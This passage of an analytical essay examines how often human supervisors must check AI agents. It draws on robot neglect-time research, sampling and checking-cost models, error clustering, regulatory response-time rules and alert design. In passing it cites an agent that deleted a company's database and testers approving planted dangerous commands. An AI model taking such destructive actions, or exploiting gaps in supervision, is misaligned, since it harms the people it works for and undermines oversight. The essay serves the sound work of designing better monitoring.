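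The numbers are too weak to establish such a jump. Each row of the table covers a different set of mistakes, because Hu and colleagues left out any that had already come to light by that step. The later rows contain only mistakes that stayed hidden for long. Some of the groups may also be tiny. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 7.7% to zero, and 7.7% could be one success in 13.

The benchmark cannot show how long a person would take to recover, because it tested no people and scored whether an agent finished, not how fast. A person could scroll back further than 20 screenshots or ask whoever set the task, but after a lapse would not have the agent's complete list of earlier actions in mind. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often human supervisors would succeed.

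However, anyone who took over would face the same damaged files and hidden mistakes. Half of the mistakes that came to light did so at least 17 steps after they were made, and 60% did so only at the final step. A supervisor who checked earlier could easily have seen nothing wrong.

In one of these runs, an agent had to order trophies for an office awards ceremony. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine, entered nine as the quantity, and placed the order. A supervisor who returned just before the agent placed the order could have fixed the mistake by changing the 9 to a 10, however long they had been away.

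## How often must a supervisor check?

A supervisor who can't watch a machine all the time has to decide how often to check it. With a robot that gradually loses its way, the supervisor can wait until its work is almost unacceptable. But with an agent that might delete a database, the supervisor has to check after the error starts and before it becomes irreversible, and nobody knows in advance when it will start.

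### How long a person can ignore a robot

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University wanted to know how many robots one person could manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. It may meet a tree after a few seconds or keep going for much longer, so its effectiveness, averaged over many trips, falls gradually with the time since the user last paid attention to it. A graph of this decline is called the robot's neglect curve.

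The neglect curve turns into a time limit once someone decides how poor a performance is acceptable. Neglect time, as Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define it, is the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below that threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. Together they limit how many identical, independent robots one person can manage:

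number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, one person can supervise at most 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or 6 robots. After leaving the first robot, the person spends 2 minutes on each of the other five and returns to the first after 10 minutes, just in time. If one of the six could wait only 3 minutes, one person could not supervise them all, because the other five take 10 minutes.

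Six is an upper limit, and the true number is probably lower. Olsen and Goodrich point out that each interaction takes more effort as the team grows, because the person has to remember what every robot was doing. If each interaction took 3 minutes instead of 2, the limit would fall to four.

To measure the curves, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Students could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but then had to leave it alone for a random time of up to 60 seconds while they guided a second robot or did arithmetic. The researchers measured how fast the robot approached its goal, as a percentage of the fastest it could have done so. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that had received a route of several points were still at about 40%. Robots that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at every junction, had fallen to zero or close to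 it.

The researchers then measured the curves of 13 more people on a search task and used them to predict how quickly 24 others would finish the task with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple surroundings, but in complex ones, people whose robots needed frequent instructions finished much sooner than predicted. With too much to supervise, they had stopped giving every robot a turn. They spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored the rest.

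A robot's performance can keep falling while its operator works out what it has been doing. Crandall and Goodrich conclude in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the operator must therefore return some time before performance reaches the acceptable minimum. The tolerable lapse is likewise shorter than the recovery window, because the supervisor needs part of that window to work out what the AI has been doing.

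Another way to measure neglect time is to record how long users leave a robot alone. Olsen and Goodrich note that the result depends on trust, since a user who distrusts the robot steps in sooner. A complacent user would produce long neglect times until an accident happened, so usage records alone can't show how long it is safe to look away.

### What an average leaves out

Imagine that 1,000 agents each work unattended for an hour. One deletes a database after ten minutes and stops, and the other 999 work perfectly. Average performance at the end of the hour is 99.9%, well above any threshold a manager is likely to set, so the calculated neglect time is more than an hour. But a company that ran 100 such agents for ten hours a day would lose about one database a day.

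Scoring the deletion more harshly barely changes the average if the scale has a minimum. Crandall and Goodrich measure performance from −1 to 1, where a negative score means the robot is moving away from its goal. If the deletion counted as −1, the average would still be 0.998. The scale has to allow a score that matches the size of the loss. If the database was worth 10,000 hours of an agent's work, the average drops to about −9, and the neglect time ends at ten minutes. Even from this figure, a supervisor would learn only when trouble tends to start, not how much time remains to deal with it.

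The choice of what to measure can also hide an error. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is closing in on its target quickly but heading into a dead end. The agent that ordered trophies for nine award categories instead of ten would have looked just as effective while it filled in the form. The robot loses only the time it takes to back out, and neglect time works well for jobs like that, in which a lapse does no permanent damage.

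### How often to look at a changing process

Researchers studied the timing of checks long before one person could manage several robots. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), written for NASA, treated a person watching a panel of instruments as sampling several changing signals. According to sampling theory, reconstructing a signal requires at least two samples per cycle of its fastest variation. If a needle takes at least 20 seconds to swing up and back, the observer has to look at least every 10 seconds.

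The share of time an instrument takes up is the number of looks per second multiplied by the length of each look:

share of time = 2W × (K × log₂(A/E) + C)

where W is the signal's highest frequency, A is the typical size of its variation, and E is the error the observer can accept. The logarithm gives the information in each reading, K is the time the observer needs per bit of information, and C is the fixed time for moving the eyes and focusing. If a look at the needle takes one second, it uses up a tenth of the observer's time, and ten such needles use up all of it.

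Most operators only need to know whether a signal is still within its limits, and don't need to reconstruct it. Senders and colleagues argue that an operator should look again when the probability that the signal has crossed a limit exceeds a threshold, which depends on how burdensome it is to look and how harmful it would be to miss the crossing. The timing of the next look therefore depends on the last reading. For example, an operator should recheck a pressure gauge sooner if it was just below the red line than if it was in the middle of its range. Their experiments supported the simpler theory of how often and how long people look, but the researchers advised caution with the extensions they had not yet tested.

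In a 1970 paper, *How often supervisor should sample*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan added the cost of sampling to the calculation. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available. Before taking a sample, the supervisor can estimate how much fresh information would improve the next setting, on average. The best interval between samples is the one with the highest payoff after subtracting the cost of sampling.

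People don't naturally find that interval. Sheridan and Rouse (1972, *Supervisory sampling and control*) asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, with a penalty for each sample. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when those were the best choice. The testers in Anthropic's experiment made the opposite error, approving most of the planted dangerous commands. One possible reason for the difference is that every sample in the laboratory task helped with the next prediction, whereas most checks on an agent find nothing to correct.

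These rules work because a needle's speed is limited, so each reading limits what the next one can be. Seeing an agent work normally is much less reassuring. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task shortly before it deleted the database. A supervisor can still check more often at predictably dangerous moments, such as just before an agent places an order, but can't rely on a gradual drift towards the limit as a warning.

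### A simple checking model

The calculations below are illustrative and do not use measured error rates. They assume that an error is equally likely to begin at any moment, that checks are brief, and that a check always detects an error that has begun. If the tolerable lapse is M and the supervisor checks every T seconds, then

share of errors caught in time = min(1, M/T)

With the 45-second tolerable lapse from the earlier example, a supervisor who checks every 180 seconds catches 45/180, or 25%, of errors in time, because each check comes soon enough only for errors that began in the previous 45 seconds. A supervisor who checks every 45 seconds catches every error in time.

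The checks also have to be regular. If the gaps alternate between 15 and 75 seconds, the average is still 45 seconds, but the share of errors the supervisor catches in time falls from 100% to 67%, because errors that begin in the first 30 seconds of each 75-second gap are caught too late.

Recovery windows also differ from one error to the next, and the supervisor doesn't know which kind is coming. One simple assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, in which short windows are common and a few are very long. If the windows have a mean of w, and recovery time plus stop delay is r, then

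share caught = exp(−r/w) × (w/T) × (1 − exp(−T/w))

The first factor, exp(−r/w), is the share of windows long enough for a supervisor to respond if they are already looking when the error begins. The rest of the formula reduces this share to account for the wait until the next check. The table compares the two cases, with r set to 15 seconds (10 to recover and 5 to stop the machine).

| Time between checks | Caught if every window lasts 60 seconds | Caught if windows average 60 seconds |
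|---|---|---|
| None (constant watching) | 100% | 78% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 72% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 61% |
| 45 seconds | 100% | 55% |
| 90 seconds | 50% | 40% |
| 180 seconds | 25% | 25% |

A supervisor who checks every 30 seconds catches about 61% of errors, although planning for the average window would suggest catching all of them. Even a supervisor who watches constantly misses 22%, because those windows close in less than the 15 seconds needed to respond. Responding faster can therefore help as much as checking more often. If the response time r falls from 15 seconds to 5, a supervisor who checks every 30 seconds catches 72% of errors, the same share as one who checks every 10 seconds but still takes 15 seconds to respond.

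Real checks also miss errors. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. If each check had that chance of revealing an error, checking every 45 seconds in the fixed case would catch 13.6% of errors instead of all of them. Three checks in the same 45 seconds would catch 36% if the checks were independent. But a person who misread the log once will probably misread it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

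Recovery time is also constant in the model. If each second away added a quarter of a second to recovery, the tolerable lapse would fall from 45 seconds to 36. The effect would be much larger with infrequent checks. After 180 seconds away, recovery would take 55 seconds and stopping the machine another 5, which would use up the whole window. The supervisor would then catch none of the errors that began during the lapse, compared with 25% if recovery time were constant.

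### What checking costs

Checking more often catches more errors but takes up more of the supervisor's time. The best interval is the one that keeps the total cost lowest:

cost per hour = checks per hour × cost of a check + errors per hour × harm per error × share missed

Suppose a supervisor earns $36 an hour and spends 10 seconds on each check, so each check costs 10 cents. The agent makes one harmful error per 1,000 hours of work, and every recovery window lasts 60 seconds. Each check then catches any error that began in the previous 45 seconds, and the chance that one began in that time is 1 in 80,000. The check pays for itself if the error would cost more than $8,000.

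With a fixed window, the supervisor should either check every 45 seconds or not check at all. Each check covers a different 45 seconds, so if one check is worth making, all of them are.

If recovery windows vary in length, an intermediate checking interval makes sense, because each extra check adds less benefit than the one before. If recovery windows are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 seconds and costs are unchanged, the best interval is about 80 seconds for a $20,000 error and about 27 seconds for a $100,000 error. At 27 seconds, the supervisor spends more than a third of the time checking a single agent.

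### When several agents need attention at once

The limit of six robots assumes they need attention one after another. Senders and colleagues treat attention as a single channel, so when two instruments need it at the same time, one has to wait, and the observer may miss something important on it in the meantime. They proposed using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how often this happens.

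A rough calculation suggests that at the limit of six robots, more than one will often need attention at once. Each robot needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12. If these needs arise at random, then whenever one robot needs attention, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the other five does too. With only three robots, the chance is 31%. The true figures would be higher, because a robot that has to wait needs attention for longer. A robot stuck behind a rock only loses time while it waits, but when an agent is making an irreversible error, the wait uses up part of the recovery window.

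While a supervisor catches up on one agent, the others add to the backlog. If each agent has the 60-second window and growing recovery time described above, and a check takes as long as a recovery, a supervisor who alternates between two agents leaves each unchecked for about 13 seconds at a time. With three agents, the gap is 40 seconds, which exceeds the 36-second limit. With five, the supervisor never catches up, because for every second spent reading one agent's log, the other four together add another second of reading.

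Errors in different agents may also coincide more often than they would by chance, because agents that share a model, a set of instructions or an outside service can all fail for the same reason, when the supervisor has the least attention to spare. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that the main concern in overseeing AI agents is how to allocate attention, whereas oversight of conventional software centred on giving commands.

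### Checking more after an error

The checking model treats every moment as equally dangerous. But an agent that has just misread a file may make its next decision on the basis of what it misread. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a model in which one error raises the chance of more. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model first published in 1971:

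current error rate = normal rate + a contribution from each past error, which fades with time

In their example, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown where the script was. It later reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already seen code containing that step.

Yan and colleagues found that forecasts of agent errors did better when they used the history of past errors than when they ignored it. This held in two collections of agent records, and in both the 90% interval for the improvement excluded zero. One collection contained 163 coding sessions from five software projects, and they tested their forecasts on 78 sessions with 52 errors. The other contained 950 runs of agents facing conflicting goals and constraints, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions.

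Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they selected the coding sessions, labelled the errors provisionally, and had already tried models on part of the test data. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because an agent working on an unusually hard task would make several errors close together even if none led to another.

Yan and colleagues used a simulation to decide when a person should take control. At any moment, either a person directs the work with AI assistance or the AI works alone. Using a person costs more, but the person can check the work, and they assume that checking makes errors less likely to cause more errors. Each handover also has a cost. A learning program tried to find the policy with the best overall score, which combined the project's quality with the costs and risks.

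The learned policy scored −93.6 when it started with the AI in charge, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout (higher is better). It scored −94.7 when it started with the person in charge, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person there. In an example run, the policy became more likely to hand control to the person after errors, and during quiet periods it checked less and became more likely to hand control back to the AI.

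The right amount of supervision depended heavily on how strongly errors clustered. In simulated runs that began with the AI in charge, the person was in control 0.9% of the time when the effect of past errors was half its baseline strength, 46.4% at baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times baseline. The cost of the person mattered about as much. Raising it from 25% below baseline to 25% above cut the person's time in control from 76.0% to 13.7%. These percentages depend on the numbers the researchers chose for the simulation, so they are not targets for real teams.

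The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. This is often untrue with agents, because their early mistakes can stay hidden for most of a run. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that detection delays could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make sustained supervision more valuable. They leave delays, and errors that need an immediate override, to future work.

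A supervisor could check more often after an error and return to longer intervals only after a quiet period. People may find this hard to keep up, because the alertness that follows a failure seems to fade after a single success. A rule could set the next few checks in advance, so that they don't depend on how alert the supervisor still feels.

### When it is better to wait

When a supervisor notices a problem, stepping in at once is usually best, but robot swarms are an exception. The robots coordinate by reacting to each other according to simple local rules, and they need time after an instruction to settle into a stable pattern. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone during that time. They found evidence of it in an experiment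 in which people steered a swarm to search for targets. Operators exploited the effect through two different strategies, which were equally successful.

An operator who wants to switch a swarm from one formation to another may do better to wait, because the robots may soon be in positions from which they can reach the new formation faster. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that such cases exist for a class of systems with linear dynamics, and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to send the new command. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that this calculation is complex because it requires working out how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible time. It suggests that the time since the last command could help estimate the best time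 in practice.

People can learn this timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people redirect a swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the best possible timing. Participants learned to come close to the best timing, and displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement more clearly could improve their performance.

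Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay a command, but the operator still has to watch the swarm to know when it is ready. The swarm studies also measure success by results such as how soon the robots reach a new goal, whereas an agent that is deleting files destroys more of them every second its supervisor waits. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is an operation that is safer to finish than to interrupt. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases could leave some records in both and others in neither.

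## What response times do safety rules allow?

How often a supervisor must check depends partly on how fast that person can respond. Regulators in several fields have chosen times that range from a few seconds for drivers and pilots to half an hour for nuclear plant operators. Some are limits on the lapse itself, such as how long a driver can look away. Others are requirements for how long a machine must keep working safely while a person takes over, and others are predictions of how quickly that person will act.

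### Limits on looking away

In the United States, NHTSA (2013) issued voluntary guidelines for screens and other electronic devices in cars. When the agency proposed them, the U.S. Department of Transportation described a 2-second limit on each glance away from the road that a device requires. A separate 12-second limit covers the total time a driver looks away during one task. NHTSA responded to the objection that it had not shown longer tasks to be less safe. The 100-car recordings give the 12-second limit some support, because tasks that took more glances or button presses were riskier.

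The American limits apply to the design of the device, so the car does not respond when a driver looks at the screen for longer. European cars must monitor the driver. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a warning when the driver has looked down, for instance at a lap or a centre console, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the driver's gaze harder to track. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the requirement has covered all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2026.

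Such a warning could have helped in Tempe. The supervisor looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so an alarm after 3.5 seconds would have left her 2.5 seconds to react, as much time as Volvo's collision warning would have given her if Uber had not switched it off. The alarm might have helped more on the previous lap, by interrupting a much longer glance.

The European system has large gaps. It need not react when the driver looks up at the roof or far to the side, and drivers can switch it off. If they ignore the warning, it may get louder, but the car keeps driving. The car may also turn the system off while a driver assistance system with its own monitoring is active, so people who supervise automation depend on different rules.

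### When the car helps to drive

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. If the driver looks away, the car must respond in stages. The table shows the deadline for each stage at speeds above 10 km/h.

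| Seconds after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 110 km/h, a car travels 550 metres in 18 seconds. The schedule therefore does little to protect a driver whose car makes a dangerous mistake just after he looks away, though it is better at breaking a habit of looking away. A separate sequence in the same regulation applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel. Even at its slowest, it would have made Joshua Brown's Tesla begin stopping after about 30 seconds. A driver who causes more than one such stop must also lose the use of the system until he restarts the car.

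Manufacturers decide how long a driver must look at the road to reset the sequence, depending on the situation, but the regulation sets a minimum of only 0.2 seconds. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people needed about 3 seconds just to place the surrounding cars in the right lanes. Manufacturers must address drivers who repeatedly glance up and down, for example by requiring a longer look. But according to the regulation, the monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else counts as attentive.

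Since then, UNECE has extended what these systems may do. The first set of amendments, UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), lets the car start manoeuvres itself and omit some requests for the driver to hold the wheel. Governments were due to vote in June 2026 on a second set, which would permit such manoeuvres away from motorways. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) summarises discussions in which China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety defects, which did not address the request for evidence. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms bring these systems too close to full automation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, also called the technology risky in its *UN endorsement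 of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026).

Both objections are about recovery time. If the driver may let go of the wheel and the car chooses when to change lanes, the driver has more to work out before correcting a mistake, but the deadlines for warnings are set as though the driver mainly needs to look up.

### When the car drives until it needs help

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, drivers don't have to watch and can use the car's screen for other things. When the car needs them back, it shuts off those activities and issues a "transition demand", which it must make more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car brings itself to a standstill, but it must wait at least 10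 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed over 25. The regulation allows for slow drivers by having the car keep driving during the 10 seconds and then stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 360 metres before it began to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, would take another 9 seconds and 163 metres. In total, the car would take about 19 seconds to stop and travel more than half a kilometre.

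The car must see far enough ahead, or know enough about the road, to cover that distance safely. For a planned event such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there, even if nobody responds. It can't anticipate a load falling off a lorry, so it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

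A driver who falls asleep has longer to respond. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before demanding that the driver take over. The car begins to stop 10 seconds after that demand, so almost a minute can pass after the driver's last sign of being awake. This delay is tolerable only because the car is still supposed to handle the traffic in the meantime.

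The regulation also sets conditions for taking over. Pressing the brake switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. After the car demands a takeover, grabbing the wheel alone gives the driver control only if the car confirms that he or she is attentive. Even so, drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled, so the car may hand over well before the driver has regained stable control.

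### The four seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification also relies on predictions of how pilots will respond to a fault. For the Boeing 737 MAX, US guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. Two MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

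On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, so a program called MCAS lowered it by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing expected pilots to counter this with a switch on the control wheel and, if the movement continued, to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the NTSB found in its 2019 recommendations on the MAX that these tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor fault that would cause it.

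In the real emergencies, the same fault set off several warnings at once. One pilot's control column shook to signal a stall, while alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the Lion Air captain raised it again, more than 20 times in all. But MCAS could restart five seconds after he released the switch, and the crew never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew cut the motor's power, but at their speed they could not move the stabiliser far enough by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

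Four seconds was a poor estimate of the time pilots would need to recognise the fault behind a cluster of contradictory warnings, choose the right procedure and complete it, though it was plausible for a first reaction to one clear symptom. Boeing had evidence of this before the MAX entered service. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

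The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require manufacturers to consider every alert a fault could trigger and how those alerts would affect pilots' responses. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about how pilots respond, developed with human factors specialists. It did not propose lengthening the four-second allowance, and a longer one based on the same simulator test would still have left out most of what confused the crews.

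The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A company might find that its staff can stop an agent 5 seconds after a single clear alert, but during a real failure those staff may also be reading error emails and answering customers.

### Half an hour without an operator

Designers of nuclear reactors generally have to show that a reactor will survive the first minutes of an accident, commonly 30 in Europe, without help from its operators. Automatic systems have to shut the reactor down and start the emergency cooling. Operators may act during that time, but designers can't rely on this in the safety case.

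In terms of the timing condition, the designer assumes that lapse and recovery together take half an hour, then builds a plant whose recovery window is longer. This gives operators time to work out which of many alarms matters, but it is expensive and depends on engineers knowing most of the serious accidents in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of what an AI agent with access to a company's computers might do. A company can still start from the same assumption and ask what its agent could damage in 30 minutes if nobody responded.

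### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to supervise AI. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

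- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 sets no time limits, either for a supervisor to notice an anomaly or for the system to halt. It comes closest to a fixed procedure for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. That procedure needs no time limit because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

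The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A provider could satisfy its wording with a paragraph in the manual, but people who are aware of the bias don't necessarily resist it. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* kept missing defects after they had seen their earlier mistakes.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, a general coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not count as high-risk.

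### A general duty or a demonstrated time

The table sets Article 14 beside the other rules.

| Field | What starts the clock | Time allowed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-car devices, US (NHTSA) | Driver looks away to use the device | 2 seconds per glance, 12 per task | Nothing; the guidelines concern design |
| Distraction warnings, EU (European Commission) | Driver looks down | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more; 6 at 20 to 50 km/h | Warning may intensify; car drives on |
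| Driver assistance (UNECE) | Driver looks away | 5 seconds to the first request; up to 18 in all | Car begins a safe stop |
| Automated lane keeping (UNECE) | Car asks the driver to take over | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | Car brings itself to a standstill |
| Boeing 737 MAX certification | Fault becomes apparent to the pilots | 4 seconds assumed | No automatic fallback for an MCAS fault |
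| Nuclear plants | Accident begins | Commonly 30 minutes with no action assumed | Automatic systems keep the plant safe |
| High-risk AI, EU (Article 14) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The gaps in the last row are reasonable because the time available to step in varies so much. A recruiter may have days to reconsider an application that the software rejected, while a surgeon may have a second to stop a robot. Any single limit would be too long to protect the patient or too short for the recruiter to meet. Fixed limits also become targets, since a carmaker that may wait 5 seconds before its first warning has little legal reason to warn after 2.

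Under a general duty, a provider can install a stop button without testing whether anyone can press it in time. A regulator could instead require each provider to demonstrate a response time for its own system. The provider would state how quickly the worst plausible errors become permanent, measure how long typical supervisors take to respond, and show that the response time plus the stop delay is shorter than the time before those errors become permanent.

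Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on users who have to supervise.

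Boeing's safety case relied on tests that left out the warnings that mattered. A useful test of supervisors would therefore reproduce the whole failure, including its warnings, and occur without notice after participants have watched a reliable system for a long time. It would also include those who never respond in its results. Such a test would need more participants than most companies would expect. If 59 randomly chosen supervisors all respond in time, the provider can be 95% confident that at least 95% of supervisors would. To be equally confident about 99% of supervisors, it would need all of 299 randomly chosen supervisors to respond in time.

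If an error could kill someone or destroy a company, even one late response in 100 may be too many, and it soon becomes impractical to test for much lower rates. The provider would then have to make the system safe even when the supervisor responds late, by having it either wait for approval or stop itself, as the lane-keeping cars do.

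## Can alerts and displays bring a supervisor back in time?

An alert can end a supervisor's lapse before they would have looked up on their own, and a good display can shorten the time they then need to understand the situation.

An alert can be about the machine, such as a message that an agent is about to delete a database, or about the supervisor, such as a chime that sounds when a driver has looked down for too long. An alert about the machine can identify the problem, but only if the machine or another program has detected it. An alert about the supervisor can sound even if neither has detected the problem. In Tempe, the software misjudged the pedestrian for more than four seconds, but a camera aimed at the supervisor would only have had to register that she was looking down. However, this kind of alert makes people look without showing them what to look for. It would not have helped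 the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who missed defects in code they were already checking.

### Alert lead time

An alert's lead time is the time between the alert and the point of no return. The alert can prevent the harm only if

lead time ≥ time to notice the alert + recovery time + stop delay

People notice a siren almost at once, but an email can sit unread until the damage is done, as happened at Knight Capital.

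The lead time depends on how soon something detects the error:

lead time = recovery window − detection delay

In the earlier example, the window is 60 seconds, and recovery and stopping take 15. If the supervisor notices the alert immediately, it has to sound within 45 seconds of the start of the error. Without an alert, the supervisor could safely look away for the same 45 seconds, because the detector simply replaces the supervisor's own monitoring. If the window is shorter than 15 seconds, even an instant alert comes too late.

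An alert can report an error only if something has detected it. The agent that ordered nine trophies instead of ten had no reason to raise an alarm, because it had counted nine categories. A second program could have caught the mistake by counting the categories itself. A program can also flag every action of a dangerous kind, such as deleting a storage volume, without judging whether the agent is right. That rule would have flagged the deletion at PocketOS, but it would also flag every intended deletion. Even at PocketOS, the alert would have helped only if the system had waited for an answer before proceeding.

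### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 10,000 actions. A detector catches 95% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. Over a million actions, the supervisor gets these alerts:

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 95 |
| Correct actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are real. The detector classifies 99% of actions correctly, but correct actions are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than real ones.

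Catching every mistake would barely help, since only 100 of 10,099 alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged one correct action in 10,000 instead of one in 100, almost half of its alerts would be real.

A designer could also limit alerts to irreversible actions, which make up 0.8% of agents' actions by Anthropic's estimate. If mistakes are as common among those actions as among the rest, the supervisor gets about 81 alerts per million actions instead of 10,094. About 99% of them are still false alarms, but a person can examine 81 alerts properly. But the designer has to know which actions are irreversible, and mistakes in all other actions no longer trigger an alert.

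False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. A supervisor who treated the detector above in this way would respond to about one alert in 100, real or false. The detector would still catch 95% of mistakes, but the supervisor would act on fewer than 1% of all mistakes.

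That calculation assumes the supervisor has to investigate each alert to tell whether it's real. If the alert shows the exact command and what it would delete, the supervisor may be able to dismiss a false alarm in a second or two and still respond to a real one. But someone who has dismissed 100 alerts in a row may dismiss the next one out of habit, as Claude Code's testers seem to have done with permission prompts.

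Chemical plants and refineries have struggled with excessive alarms for decades. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, recommends that an operator receive no more than about one alarm every 10 minutes on average during normal operation. At the 1% false alarm rate above, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute would reach that limit with false alarms alone. A real alert would come about once every 17.5 hours of work. With five such agents, the supervisor would get a false alarm every two minutes on average.

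The plant guidance is only a rough comparison, because a plant alarm is supposed to require the operator to act. A supervisor could handle more than one agent alert every 10 minutes if each can be dismissed at a glance, but fewer if each requires reading a long log.

### Graded alerts and alerts to several senses

A driver who is looking at a phone will not see an icon on the dashboard. Many cars therefore add sound or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Politis, Brewster and Pollick showing that people are more likely to respond when an alert reaches several senses at once.

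Not every comparison finds a clear benefit. Ma, Brady and colleagues (2026) gave people visual warnings, sounds or both in a driving simulator for *Exploring Mixed-Reality for Enhancing Driver Warning Systems*. Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly, although their patterns of brain activity did differ between visual and sound warnings. With only six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference, and neither measure shows which warning brings a driver back soonest.

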